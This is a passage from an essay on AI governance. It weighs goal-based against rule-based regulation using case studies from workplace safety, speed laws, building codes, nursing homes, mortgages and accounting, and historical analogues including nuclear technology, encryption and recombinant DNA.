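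|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Technology that changes faster than officials can rewrite rules | Stable practices | Mostly a goal |
| Variety of cases | Many kinds of firm and activity | The same situation, over and over | A goal for general-purpose models, a rule for common uses |
| Severity of harm | Harm that a firm can pay for afterwards | Rare but catastrophic harm | A rule for the worst risks |
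| Who holds the information | Firms know more, and the regulator can check results | The regulator knows enough to write a good rule | Firms know more, but results are hard to check |
| Competence and motives of firms | Expert firms that share the objective | Firms that lack expertise or gain from cutting corners | Depends on the firm |

The sharpest conflict is between the severity of possible harm, which favors a rule, and the pace of change, which favors a goal. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1993 that the threat of a penalty may not deter a firm if the harm it could cause, for example by selling contaminated food, far exceeds its assets. A developer whose model helped someone start an epidemic could not compensate the victims either, so the law has to prevent the dangerous conduct before any harm occurs. But a rule prevents only the disasters that its drafters foresaw, and in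 a fast-changing field they are likely to miss some.

Developers know their models better than any regulator does, which is a reason to set goals and let them choose the safeguards. This argument is weaker than it first appears, because the regulator must still judge whether they chose well. Like a nuclear inspector, it has to rely on predictions, since the disaster it is trying to prevent has not happened. A firm told to keep risk acceptable also has no definite target. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major AI framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or explained how to verify that a system meets such a threshold.

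The largest developers have the expertise to interpret a broad duty. A small company that buys an AI system may not, and might well prefer to be told what to do. But expertise does not guarantee good motives. Decker reports that when a lot of money is at stake, firms may look for loopholes in rules and dispute the meaning of goals, so neither approach is enough alone. This is an argument for applying both to frontier developers, even though they are the firms best able to work with a goal.

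These conflicts are easier to manage if a legislature applies the tests to each duty separately. A deadline for reporting serious incidents can be an exact rule, because it need not change with each generation of models and an inspector can check the date. A duty to find out what a new model can do needs more flexibility, because methods for evaluating models go out of date. A duty not to release a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon is the hard case, because the technology changes quickly and the harm would be catastrophic.

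### Prohibiting conduct or licensing people

Mingdong He thinks legislators should first ask a different question, which is whether a law prohibits conduct or licenses people (Legal Theory Blog, *He on the Form of an AI Rule*, 2026). He calls a law that prohibits conduct a "floor" and one that licenses people a "ceiling". A ban on selling AI toys that manipulate children would be a floor, while a law against training a large model without an agency's permission would be a ceiling.

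Mingdong He offers a six-part test that classifies a draft provision from its text alone, so legislators can use it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Applied clause by clause to the EU's AI Act, the test classifies the articles on prohibited practices as floors and the conformity assessment system that high-risk products must go through before sale as a ceiling. The results don't follow political lines, since a prohibition that safety advocates want and a standards body that industry proposed fall into the same category.

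In a companion paper, the subject of Legal Theory Blog's *He on a Hohfeldian Analysis of AI Governance* (2026), Mingdong He uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis of legal relations to explain why the difference should matter. A floor gives someone a duty, and a person who fulfils it has nothing more to fear from that law. A ceiling gives an agency the power to change a researcher's legal position even if the researcher has done nothing wrong. He argues that the wording of a law does little to restrain such a power, and that firms have a strong incentive to capture the agency that holds it.

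Prohibitions and licences differ, but choosing between them doesn't settle the choice between goals and rules. A prohibition can be exact, like a speed limit, or open-ended, like the duty to drive prudently, and so can the standard for a licence. Diver noticed in 1983 that licensing standards tend to be vaguer than prohibitions, because officials use them to predict future conduct and often have to compare applicants. He expected more exact standards for driving and occupational licences, since officials decide so many of those cases. An AI licence granted automatically to any company that passed a published list of tests would leave the agency far less power than one that depended on the public interest.

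Some laws are also hard to classify. Conformity assessment approves products rather than people, and the AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, which is different from asking an official for permission. Prohibitions also differ in kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divided 127 of them into those on conduct and those on a model's capabilities. The prohibitions were concentrated in areas such as manipulation and children's safety, where existing law already forbids the conduct, specifies whom it binds and provides a way to enforce it. Capability bans had no such precedent in domestic AI law and appeared in only a handful of jurisdictions. A legislature that chose a floor would still have to decide between the two kinds, and capability bans are much harder to introduce.

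The evidence on cost only weakly supports preferring floors. Mingdong He cites data showing that the cost of complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, declines steadily as firms get larger. But the GDPR mostly imposes duties on organisations that handle personal data, and few of them need permission first. The data may therefore show only that regulation is harder on small firms. Decker reports complaints that small firms struggle to interpret broad goals and also can't afford lawyers to explain complicated rules.

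Mingdong He accepts that some fields need ceilings, using the authorisation of medicines to identify them, but concludes that frontier AI research is not one of them. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale are more favourable to licensing. In a paper that barnoldlaw's *Regulating AI* (2023) summarises, they argue that reacting to AI after the event has allowed foreseeable harm to vulnerable people, often with little chance of redress, and propose licensing high-risk systems before deployment. The two positions are partly compatible, because a government could leave research free and license what companies release.

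Allen and colleagues, who want a regulator to license the laboratories themselves, disagree more directly with Mingdong He. Shavell's argument supports them if research alone could cause harm too large for any later penalty to deter, for example because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release. A legislature has to estimate that risk to decide whether to adopt a licensing proposal, though not to classify the proposal.

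## What happened when other fields replaced rules with goals?

Since the 1970s, governments have replaced detailed rules with broad goals in fields including factory safety and nursing care, and some have partly returned to rules. Decker gathered many of these cases. None was a controlled experiment, so researchers can only compare the results of a change with the years before it or with a country that kept its rules, and other things also differed in both comparisons.

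### British workplaces after 1974

In the early 1970s, British employers faced nine main groups of safety statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. Löfstedt (2011), in *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, an independent review for the British government, describes how that system ended. An inquiry under Lord Robens reported in 1972 that the system's most basic defect was "too much law". Legislators had added rules in response to particular accidents and had paid more attention to machinery and premises than to how people worked.

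Parliament responded with the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which places broad duties on the people who create risks. Its central duty requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, according to a textbook quoted in a UK Parliament briefing. The Health and Safety Executive expects them to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. For example, a workshop would have to fit a £200 guard to a saw that could take off someone's hand, but it probably wouldn't have to spend £200,000 to remove a small step in a storeroom that staff enter once a year.

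The Executive's Approved Codes of Practice fill in much of the detail. Departing from a code is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors charge an employer with breaking the underlying duty and prove that it departed from a relevant part of a code, the court will treat the breach as proved unless the employer shows that it complied in some other way. Section 40 of the Act also makes a defendant prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal upheld that burden as justified and proportionate, according to *David Janway Davies v Health & Safety Executive (2002)*, a case note from the LCCSA, an association of London solicitors.

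Britain recorded 651 fatal injuries at work in 1974 and 171 in 2010/11, a drop of nearly three-quarters. Reported non-fatal injuries fell by 70% between 1974 and 2007. Part of the improvement came from people moving into safer jobs. Research for the Executive attributed 24% of a recent ten-year fall in the fatal injury rate to the decline of manufacturing and heavy industry, and about half of the fall in the non-fatal rate since 1986 to changes in occupation.

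It is much harder to say how much of the rest is due to the Act, and harder still to say how much is due to its goal-based form. Löfstedt found little peer-reviewed research on the direct effect of legislation on injuries. In one survey, almost 70% of businesses named legal obligations among their three main reasons for managing health and safety. This is good evidence that employers respond to law, but they might have responded to a well-maintained rule book too, and nobody knows how many workers would have died under one.

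The rules didn't disappear either. Twenty years after the Act, Britain still had 367 sets of health and safety regulations. Some had been introduced after disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, and others implemented European directives. By 2011 there were about 200, along with 53 approved codes. The Executive prefers exact rules where hazards are high, where it needs to bring the worst firms up to an acceptable level, or where fair competition requires everyone to do the same thing. The British record therefore supports combining a broad duty with many detailed rules, but it doesn't show how the duty would have worked alone.

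Small firms have had the most trouble with the duty to do what is "reasonably practicable". They spend almost six times as much per employee on risk assessments as large firms do. Controlling the risks of lifting and carrying cost small organisations £341 per employee and large ones £37. Many small firms don't know what the duty requires, so they hire consultants, who may sell them precautions the law doesn't require. Some firms write long documents about every possible risk and neglect the serious ones. Large firms can misread the duty too. In 2011 the holiday company Butlins banned bumping on its bumper cars, citing health and safety, although nothing in the law or guidance prohibited it.

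Even so, Löfstedt rejected lighter duties for small firms, since they tend to have more accidents and many work in dangerous trades such as construction. He recommended clearer guidance instead, and an exemption for self-employed people whose work could not harm anyone else. He also reported that a typical small business can expect an accident only once in fourteen years, which helps to explain the confusion. A firm with a clean record after ten years can't tell whether its precautions are good or excessive, or whether it has just been lucky.

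Solicitors in England and Wales reacted similarly when their regulator replaced many detailed rules in 2011 with ten principles, required outcomes and some non-binding examples of good behaviour. Some lawyers treated the examples as rules. The regulator worried that small firms were doing more than they needed to and passing the cost on to clients, though it also saw new kinds of firm finding new ways to comply. Three years after the change, its handbook was still more than 400 pages long.

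### Montana without a daytime speed limit

According to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, from local radio station 930 KMPT, Montana had a "reasonable and prudent" speed law from 1955 until 1974, when a national limit of 55 mph took effect. Montana partly returned to the old standard in 1995, after the national limit ended. Trucknews' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits* reported that the state had no numerical daytime limit for cars and light trucks but kept fixed limits at night.

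Robert King and Cass Sunstein studied the change in 1999. According to Decker, they found that the speed and safety of Montana's own drivers changed little, which suggests that informal norms had already governed their driving. But they found a significant increase in fast and somewhat reckless driving by tourists, and speculated that the state had become a "speed magnet" for people who thought the new law meant no limit at all.

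This split between residents and visitors is the most useful part of the study, because both groups drove under the same law. If its wording alone had determined how fast people drove, residents should have sped up too. Many residents probably knew what other Montanans considered prudent, and some had driven under the same words before 1974, advantages that tourists lacked. The law also led to more roadside arguments with police and a backlog of contested cases in the courts, although drivers seem to have become more used to it over time. Three years was too short a time to find out whether the arguments would have died down.

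The law ended because of one of those contested cases. On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for eight miles at a steady 85 mph. The road was dry and almost empty, but narrow and hilly, with no shoulders. The officer thought 85 was too fast but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable, and he noticed nothing else unsafe about the driving. Two juries convicted Stanko.

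During the appeal in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court asked the state's Attorney General how fast someone could drive a new car, on a clear day and a dry road with little traffic, and be sure of obeying the law. He answered that it would depend on the place, the driver's judgement and ultimately an officer's discretion. None of the roughly 190 officers who patrolled the roads had guidelines on what speed broke the law. The statute listed factors such as traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight and the view ahead, but did not specify how to weigh them.

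The court held, by four votes to three, that the speed provision was too vague to satisfy the state constitution's guarantee of due process, because it gave drivers no fair warning of what was criminal and police no common standard for deciding whom to charge. The majority added that a safe speed on such a road depends on sight lines and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally work out before they put up a sign. Montana could still punish careless and reckless driving.

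British employers can also be prosecuted under an open-ended duty, yet that duty has survived for half a century. One difference is that an approved code gives employers at least one accepted way to comply before anything goes wrong, while Montana's drivers had nothing comparable. The contrast is only suggestive, because the British appeal concerned the burden of proof rather than vagueness, the issue in Montana. But it fits the Montana judges' complaint about missing guidelines.

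The legislature adopted numerical limits the following year. Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions, MCA* now sets a daytime limit of 70 mph on ordinary highways. The old standard still applies below that limit, so people must drive more slowly when conditions require it.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand's building codes were so complicated by the 1980s that inspectors chose which provisions to enforce. A 1986 review found that they were expensive to comply with and gave builders little room to use cheaper methods. Parliament replaced them with the Building Act 1991 and a performance-based code, which came into force on 1 January 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the purpose was to help the economy by making building more innovative and efficient. Builders could use any design that met the code's objectives and could ask either the local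 council or a private certifier to confirm that it did.

From about the mid-1990s, moisture began to damage new homes. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, a conference paper by two economists, blame a combination of features:

- a fashion for Mediterranean-style houses with a continuous outer skin
- no cavity behind that skin to let water drain away
- framing timber that nobody had treated against rot.

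Builders and designers had adopted these features at different times and for different reasons. Each removed a defence that had kept older houses dry, and hardly anyone considered the effect of removing them all. Water that got through the cladding soaked into the timber frame and rotted it.

Decker gives an estimate of 42,000 affected homes and a cost of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, or about NZ$270,000 per home. The number of homes is very uncertain, since Zuccollo and Hensen report a range of 22,000 to 89,000.

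The political scientist Peter May, whose 2003 study Decker summarises, saw a race to the bottom in the standards that builders applied to alternative designs. In his account, the reliance on private certifiers was a weakness. The building industry lacked settled professional norms, and some people abused their positions. Councils could have been stricter, but many went easy on developers to attract them. A 2002 government review also criticised the goals themselves as incomplete and short of detail.

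May concluded that the problems would still have arisen under the old rules, because demand for apartments and Mediterranean-style homes was growing anyway. But he thought that under a more prescriptive regime someone would probably have identified and dealt with them before they became a crisis. Builders know how a familiar method tends to fail, whereas the new combination had no track record. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*, a later discussion of the same case, describes a related weakness: dozens of councils applied the goals separately, with little feedback about what was going wrong.

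The cost of the damage doesn't prove that the reform did more harm than good. Layton's cost-benefit analysis arrived at a net figure of about NZ$1.4 billion, valued as of 1991. By that estimate, a productivity gain of 1.8% a year from the new approach would have been enough to offset the damage. It is fair to weigh possible gains against the rotten houses, but the 1.8% is what the country needed to break even, not a measured gain. The estimate also adds up gains and losses across the whole country, so a family whose house is falling apart could be worse off even if the country broke even.

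Many of the people who made the mistakes never paid for them. The law made builders, architects and the authorities that approved the work jointly liable, but many building firms were limited companies that had disappeared by the time the owners sued. Councils ended up with most of the cost, and the government then used taxpayers' money to subsidise repairs. Shavell's warning about firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause therefore applies even without a catastrophe, if the damage appears slowly and the firm closes first.

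Parliament changed the law in 2004, and Zuccollo and Hensen describe the new version as more prescriptive. Mumford (2010), in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, considers the 1991 regime a demonstrable failure, but notes that its successor was still performance-based, though more conservative. Two government reports from the early 2000s had also opposed a return to heavy prescription, so even the people responding to the failure thought goals were worth keeping.

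Fire safety shows that a goal-based system can rely on private experts without failing. In the United States, engineers often certify that an unusual building would resist fire well enough, a role much like that of New Zealand's certifiers. They have to judge the building against hypothetical fires, using computer models that are poor at predicting how frightened people will behave. May found gaps in accountability similar to New Zealand's, but thought the engineers' stronger professional standards had made those gaps less damaging.

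### Counting pictures in nursing homes

Nursing-home regulation is the best-known example in favour of goals. In 1987 the Australian government, unions, the industry and consumer groups negotiated 31 broad standards, which replaced a more rule-based system from 1988. One standard required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a "homelike environment". Most American states, by contrast, had more than a thousand rules for nursing homes. Braithwaite, a criminologist, studied both countries and concluded in 2002 that the Australian approach worked better.

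Decker relates two of his examples. Inspectors in Illinois had to count the pictures on the walls, presumably to judge how homelike a home was, so before an inspection staff would tear pictures out of magazines and tape them above the beds. Another rule required homes to record how many residents attended activities, so staff would wheel sleeping residents into the room and mark them as present. One administrator told him, "Give us the rules, and we'll play the game."

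This is creative compliance with a poor proxy. Pictures may well be more common in homes where residents feel comfortable, but taping them up doesn't make anyone comfortable. An Australian home could not pass with so little effort, because its staff had to ask residents what would make the place feel like home and how much private space they wanted. The answers differ from person to person, which is why Braithwaite thought no list of rules could fully capture them.

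A thousand rules did not even produce consistency, which is supposed to be their main advantage. One inspector reported using about 10% of them repeatedly and said that most never came up. With so many to choose from, inspectors had a great deal of discretion, as New Zealand's building inspectors had before 1991.

The comparison is weaker as evidence about goals in general. It compares 31 standards that the affected groups had negotiated together with an enormous and badly neglected rule book, so Australia's advantage may come partly from the negotiation or simply from the shorter list. The two countries' nursing homes also differed in other ways. The case does show fairly well that exact rules can make staff behave absurdly when only residents can judge whether the objective has been met.

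### Safe and sound lending, and rules before Enron

Goal-based regulation of American mortgages went badly. Between 1982 and 2009, the main constraint on banks' mortgage lending was that it should be "safe and sound" and consistent with "prudent" underwriting (the checks a lender makes before approving a loan). A handbook offered non-binding guidance. Regulators let bank managers decide which practices were unsafe, reasoning that managers could respond to a changing market faster than officials could.

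They did respond quickly, with mortgages that were unfamiliar and often unsafe. Critics such as Di Lorenzo, whose 2012 study Decker cites, argue that these products raised banks' short-term profits and pushed home ownership to an unsustainable level. When the market collapsed, borrowers lost heavily. The objective had been access to credit, and the crash wiped out whatever access the new loans had provided.

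The Federal Reserve issued more exact rules in 2008, including a ban on lending without regard to whether the borrower could repay. Congress went further in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which set minimum underwriting standards, banned loans with little or no documentation, limited penalties for early repayment, and stopped lenders from paying brokers according to the terms of the loans they arranged. A rule like the last one can remove a broker's reason to reinterpret "prudent", because the broker no longer earns more for selling a worse loan.

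The goal alone can't explain the crash, because the same principles had been in force since 1982, long before the worst lending. Something else must have changed, and the obvious candidates are investors' appetite for packaged mortgages and a long rise in house prices. Requiring prudence didn't stop the worst lending once it became very profitable, and a bank that wanted to believe house prices would keep rising could sincerely call almost any loan prudent.

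In accounting, by contrast, people blamed rules for a disaster. American accounting relied on detailed rules because they made companies' reports comparable, and because accountants who feared lawsuits wanted clear lines to point to. But executives could design deals around those lines. For example, US practice let a company leave a partnership's debts off its own accounts if outside investors supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital, which encouraged companies to raise exactly 3% from outsiders.

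After the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in the early 2000s, critics argued that such rules had encouraged creative compliance. Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a move towards principles, and the Commission later drew up a timetable for adopting the more principles-based international standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (a US body, though Decker places it in the UK) endorsed a move away from rules in 2002. Enthusiasm then faded as people worried that principles would leave too much to judgement.

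The scandals are weaker evidence against rules than that debate suggests. At least one of Enron's partnerships fell short of even the 3% minimum, and WorldCom booked billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which the rules already forbade. A principle might have made the legal tricks harder to defend, but it would have done little to stop executives who were prepared to break whatever law applied.

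### What the cases have in common

Goals worked better where failure quickly became visible to someone outside the firm. The table compares the five cases in which a broad goal actually governed conduct.

| Case | Who judged compliance | How soon failure showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | Employers, then inspectors and courts | At once for accidents, decades for some diseases | Mostly good |
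| Montana roads | Drivers, then police and courts | At once for crashes | Mixed |
| New Zealand homes | Builders, then councils or private certifiers | After years | Bad |
| Australian nursing homes | Staff, then inspectors | Day to day, for anyone who asked residents | Good |
| American mortgages | Bank managers, then regulators | After years, when borrowers defaulted | Bad |

Britain provides a small test of this pattern within a single system. Its record is stronger on accidents than on diseases. Löfstedt reports an estimated 8,000 cancer deaths a year from past exposure to harmful substances at work, though much of that exposure probably occurred before the Act. For asbestos, which may not make people ill for decades, Britain adds specific regulations and licences to the general duty. In practice, British regulators also seem to have concluded that a broad duty needs more support when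 its failures take years to appear.

Five cases are far too few to establish a law of regulation, and Montana fits the pattern only loosely, since the goal there failed for lack of notice. The pattern does agree with earlier research. *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May, 2007) found that it was too often unclear who had to answer for results in building, fire, food and nuclear safety, and warned that this could let industry capture regulators in subtle ways. The faults of a dangerous AI model, like those of a leaky house, could take years to appear, so several years without a disaster would be weak evidence that a developer had interpreted its duty well.

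The return to rules in Montana, New Zealand and American lending does not by itself show that goals fail, because legislators react to disasters, and people who lost their homes are easier to see than people who saved a little on a cheaper one. Zuccollo and Hensen argue that New Zealand's government stepped in because the owners were a vocal group with large losses, so we can infer little from its intervention about whether the country as a whole was worse off. They conclude that a goal-based law that gives people room to experiment needs a plan for large losses that fall on a few of them, or politicians will improvise one and may rewrite the law in the process.

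The choice of cases introduces another bias. Decker points out that most of the available examples come from places that switched to goals, because a switch attracts attention. Researchers are unlikely to study a rule book that has worked tolerably for forty years, or a broad duty that people have learned to live with. Decker also warns that how good an approach is always depends on what the alternative would have achieved in the same place, which researchers have seldom tried to measure.

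## What can earlier technologies teach about governing AI?

New Zealand's two building codes both governed buildings, but comparing AI with nuclear power or the early internet means applying a result from one technology to another. The argument is that if an earlier technology shared certain features with AI, and those features explain why a form of governance worked or failed, then the same form should work or fail for AI.

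Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once feared. One explanation is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can count. Advanced AI needs specialised chips, which are also hard to make and easy to count, so inspecting chips should help limit dangerous AI.

Each step in the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons can fail. Chips may be a poor match for uranium, because a finished AI model is a file that anyone can copy. Uranium controls may not explain why some countries never built bombs, since they may have gone without mainly because an ally promised to defend them. Even if both steps hold, AI may have some other feature, such as enormous commercial demand, that makes the same controls much harder to maintain.

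### Four technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines four technologies. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mozilla had published a statement calling for the kind of openness associated with the internet, and the Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause like the one geneticists once observed.

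| Technology | What came first | What happened | Where the likeness to AI breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | State ownership and secrecy, then a shared goal of peaceful use | Weapons spread slowly, but the risk of war remains | AI's products are digital, and commercial uses lead |
| The internet | A shared goal of open, connected networks | Rapid growth, with less control for governments | The early internet posed no obvious danger to life |
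| Encryption | Detailed export restrictions | Determined users got it anyway, and ordinary users were less secure | Encryption began as a government technology, and its risks are probably smaller |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists' own principles | Early success, then a serious breach in 2018 | Researchers agreed about the risks and worked with physical material |

Nuclear governance in the United States began with rules. In 1946 Congress gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and banned exchanges of information with other countries about industrial uses. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb three years later. From 1953 the United States promoted a different goal, sharing peaceful nuclear technology while discouraging weapons, and detailed controls on materials, tests and missiles followed over several decades. President Kennedy had feared that as many as 25 countries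 might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired it, and one of them, South Africa, gave its weapons up. But Vermeer notes that the early sharing programme probably sped up the spread of weapons, though it also produced much of the system that now slows that spread.

The internet's designers started with the goal of letting separate networks of any design exchange data. They worked out the technical standards in public documents called Requests for Comments. The US government paid for the early research and was an important first customer, but it left most design decisions to the engineers and handed its main network to private companies in 1995. Governments lost some control under this arrangement. The main standards body refused when American officials asked it to change its protocols to allow lawful interception of messages.

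Vermeer also uses the internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, which comes from a 1980 book on controlling technology. A new technology is easy to change before anyone can see what needs changing, but by the time the harm is clear, it is hard to change. For instance, a different design for the internet's domain name system might have made censorship harder, but few people were thinking about censorship when engineers built it.

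His preference among the four precedents depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI stays expensive and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor, he thinks parts of the nuclear model may fit. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most of it to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it becomes both dangerous and cheap to build, he prefers the geneticists' approach and treats encryption as a warning.

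### Asilomar and the guidelines that loosened

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a modified microbe could escape and cause cancer. Many leading scientists voluntarily stopped their experiments, and a committee convened through the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists in the rest of the world to suspend certain kinds of experiments. The biochemist Paul Berg, who led the effort, later wrote that laboratories in universities and industry "universally observed" the pause.

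About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, journalists and officials also came. They agreed that research should resume under the general principle that precautions should match the estimated risk. An experiment with harmless bacteria would need little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while the most dangerous experiments should not go ahead.

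The US National Institutes of Health turned this principle into detailed guidelines in 1976. The agency set four levels of physical containment and, for riskier work, required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Institutions that received its funding had to comply. Over the next few years, experiments and experience suggested that most of the work was much safer than people had feared, so the agency began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments were exempt or needed only modest precautions.

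This is a good example of a goal that produced exact but revisable rules. The rules were based on an estimate of risk, which scientists could test by checking whether the bacteria survived. They were also a funding agency's own guidelines, so the agency could revise them without waiting for Congress.

The recombinant DNA case is weaker evidence that the guidelines prevented a disaster. If the danger was always small, careless laboratories might have done no harm either. The agreement is also little guide to how governments that cheat would behave. The Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme in the same decade, and later used genetic engineering in it. Vermeer deliberately leaves weapons out of his analysis, so he can describe recombinant DNA as having no dual use, meaning no military use alongside its civilian one.

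The same community did less well with CRISPR, a far more precise tool for editing genes. In 2015, scientists called for a pause on editing embryos in ways that later generations would inherit. Three years later, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. The work broke Chinese regulations, and he was sentenced to three years in prison for it. Other researchers had known about it and had not stopped him. Scientists then called for a global moratorium, but this time many of their leading colleagues thought it unnecessary or unhelpful.

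Vermeer attributes the contrast partly to the question each group faced. The Asilomar scientists were a small group who limited their discussion to laboratory safety, while embryo editing involved more money, more people and ethical disputes that no experiment could settle. AI looks more like embryo editing. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause on training the largest models failed at once, and Vermeer observes that many of its signatories ignored it. He thought an incident that made the danger obvious might change the result.

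### Encryption rules that outlived their purpose

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, it was almost entirely a government activity in the United States. Then academics invented public key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key, and companies began to want it.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing access to them. It tried to stop public funding for cryptography research and failed. It then warned the organisers of a symposium that they would be breaking arms export rules, which led to bad publicity and hearings in Congress. In 1979 the agency tried talking to academics, and the two sides agreed that some security review of research was legitimate but should be limited.

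That agreement faded over the next two decades. The government classed encryption as a munition and let companies export strong versions only if they met conditions, such as setting aside a spare key for the authorities. Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption, and companies felt shut out of the decisions.

One rule limited exported software to 40-bit encryption keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tests a million a second needs nearly 13 days to try them all, while one that tests a billion a second needs about 18 minutes. So keys of this fixed length gave less protection as computers got faster. Freethink's *Governing AGI* adds that technology companies balked at maintaining separate American and international versions, and the weaker standard became the global default, even for Americans.

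In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. Court cases over free speech and new legislation weakened the export controls further, and the government dismantled most of them within a few years. But many programs still contained the weak "export-grade" option, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could exploit it. Weakening encryption for export also contributed to flaws disclosed in 2023 in a radio standard used by emergency services.

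Vermeer thinks the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But the people the NSA most wanted to monitor could still get it, and they were also the most motivated to do so.

### Does encryption count against early AI rules?

Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows division, uses encryption as an example of a pattern in which the US government controls a technology and abuse follows, in his September 2026 essay *Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…*. Neely (2026), in *AI regulation*, a short commentary on the essay, describes the pattern as abuse of the controls themselves. Sinofsky had made a related argument in a July interview, *Steven Sinofsky: AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (2026), that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it and that existing law may already cover many of the risks. Neely adds that rules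 written before anyone agrees on how a technology fails tend to lock in the wrong remedy and are hard to remove.

The export-grade flaws are strong evidence for that last point. But the encryption timeline doesn't fit the claim that the government acted too early. The 1979 understanding came early and had academic support. The trouble grew over the next twenty years, as commercial use expanded and officials stopped consulting the people affected. To avoid a repeat, policymakers could give an AI rule an expiry date or require regular reviews, as California does with its compute threshold.

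The encryption rules also kept a protective product away from people who needed it. A duty to contain dangerous experiments would work very differently. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that badly designed experiments by AI companies in the summer of 2026 led to cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved had not been released, so rules about public release would not have helped. Neely would rely on existing law against computer misuse and negligence, which can punish a company afterwards. MacCarthy and Beier want officials to oversee a process for setting research protocols beforehand.

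The best reply to Sinofsky is what happened in June 2026, when the United States had no law designed for the problem. The government used export controls, which it had once used on encryption, against Anthropic's most powerful models. According to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, the order barred every foreign national from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Fortune (2026) that the government was right to act on an urgent security risk but found that it had only one regulatory tool. The restrictions eased within weeks.

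Sinofsky could answer that this is exactly the kind of control he fears. The order was a private letter, and ChinaTalk reported that some of its details were still not public. The objection is fair, but it supports passing a law with published criteria and a right of appeal. The lack of AI-specific rules did not keep the government out, and it left officials to improvise in private. This weakens the case for waiting more than it weakens the warning about abuse, which would apply to a new regulator too.

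### The argument over nuclear weapons

People who want strict international limits on AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. AI and nuclear technology both have civilian and military uses, both take extraordinary resources to develop, and some experts believe that both could kill a large part of humanity. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies the comparison to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Building the most advanced AI takes a huge number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so it argues that governments could ban this work without intruding on ordinary people any more than nuclear controls do.

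Vermeer's main doubt is that those controls would have to cover AI's end products, which are code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Nuclear controls concentrate on physical things because secrets can't be recovered once lost, and other countries can rediscover them anyway. Inspectors can't count the copies of stolen code or weights the way they can count the chips in a data centre.

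The advocates have an answer for new models, because training them still requires the chips, but it becomes less convincing as the computing needed falls. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year. In ten years it would take about ten chips. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that meaningful AI development might one day be possible on a laptop, but argues that governments need not allow the improvements in chips and algorithms that would lead there.

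That reply changes the comparison because governments would now have to restrict research into algorithms. Such research produces knowledge, and neither nuclear secrecy nor encryption controls contained knowledge for long. The nuclear comparison therefore supports monitoring large data centres now much better than it supports a ban that must last for decades.

The two sides also disagree about whether governments would agree to limits. Hiroshima, Nagasaki and later tests showed what nuclear weapons do, and military planners could describe a nuclear war in detail. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that accounts of an AI catastrophe lacked the same detail and rigour. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described barely controlled races between companies and between the United States and China, with little sign of an arms control agreement. But the nuclear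 non-proliferation treaty came 23 years after the first bombs, so its absence in the early years would have been poor evidence that it was impossible.

### Six lessons from emerging technologies

Other researchers have looked for lessons in the general study of new technologies instead of in one close match. Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, read 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and compared them with research on fields such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology. They drew six lessons:

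- Governments should share decisions with civil society and business, and keep any one group from dominating.
- The state can do more than correct market failures. It can also reduce harm, help the public take part and settle disputes between interests.
- Technology policy should aim at societal benefit as well as growth.
- Countries should collaborate on research, with help from diplomats, instead of treating AI as a race.
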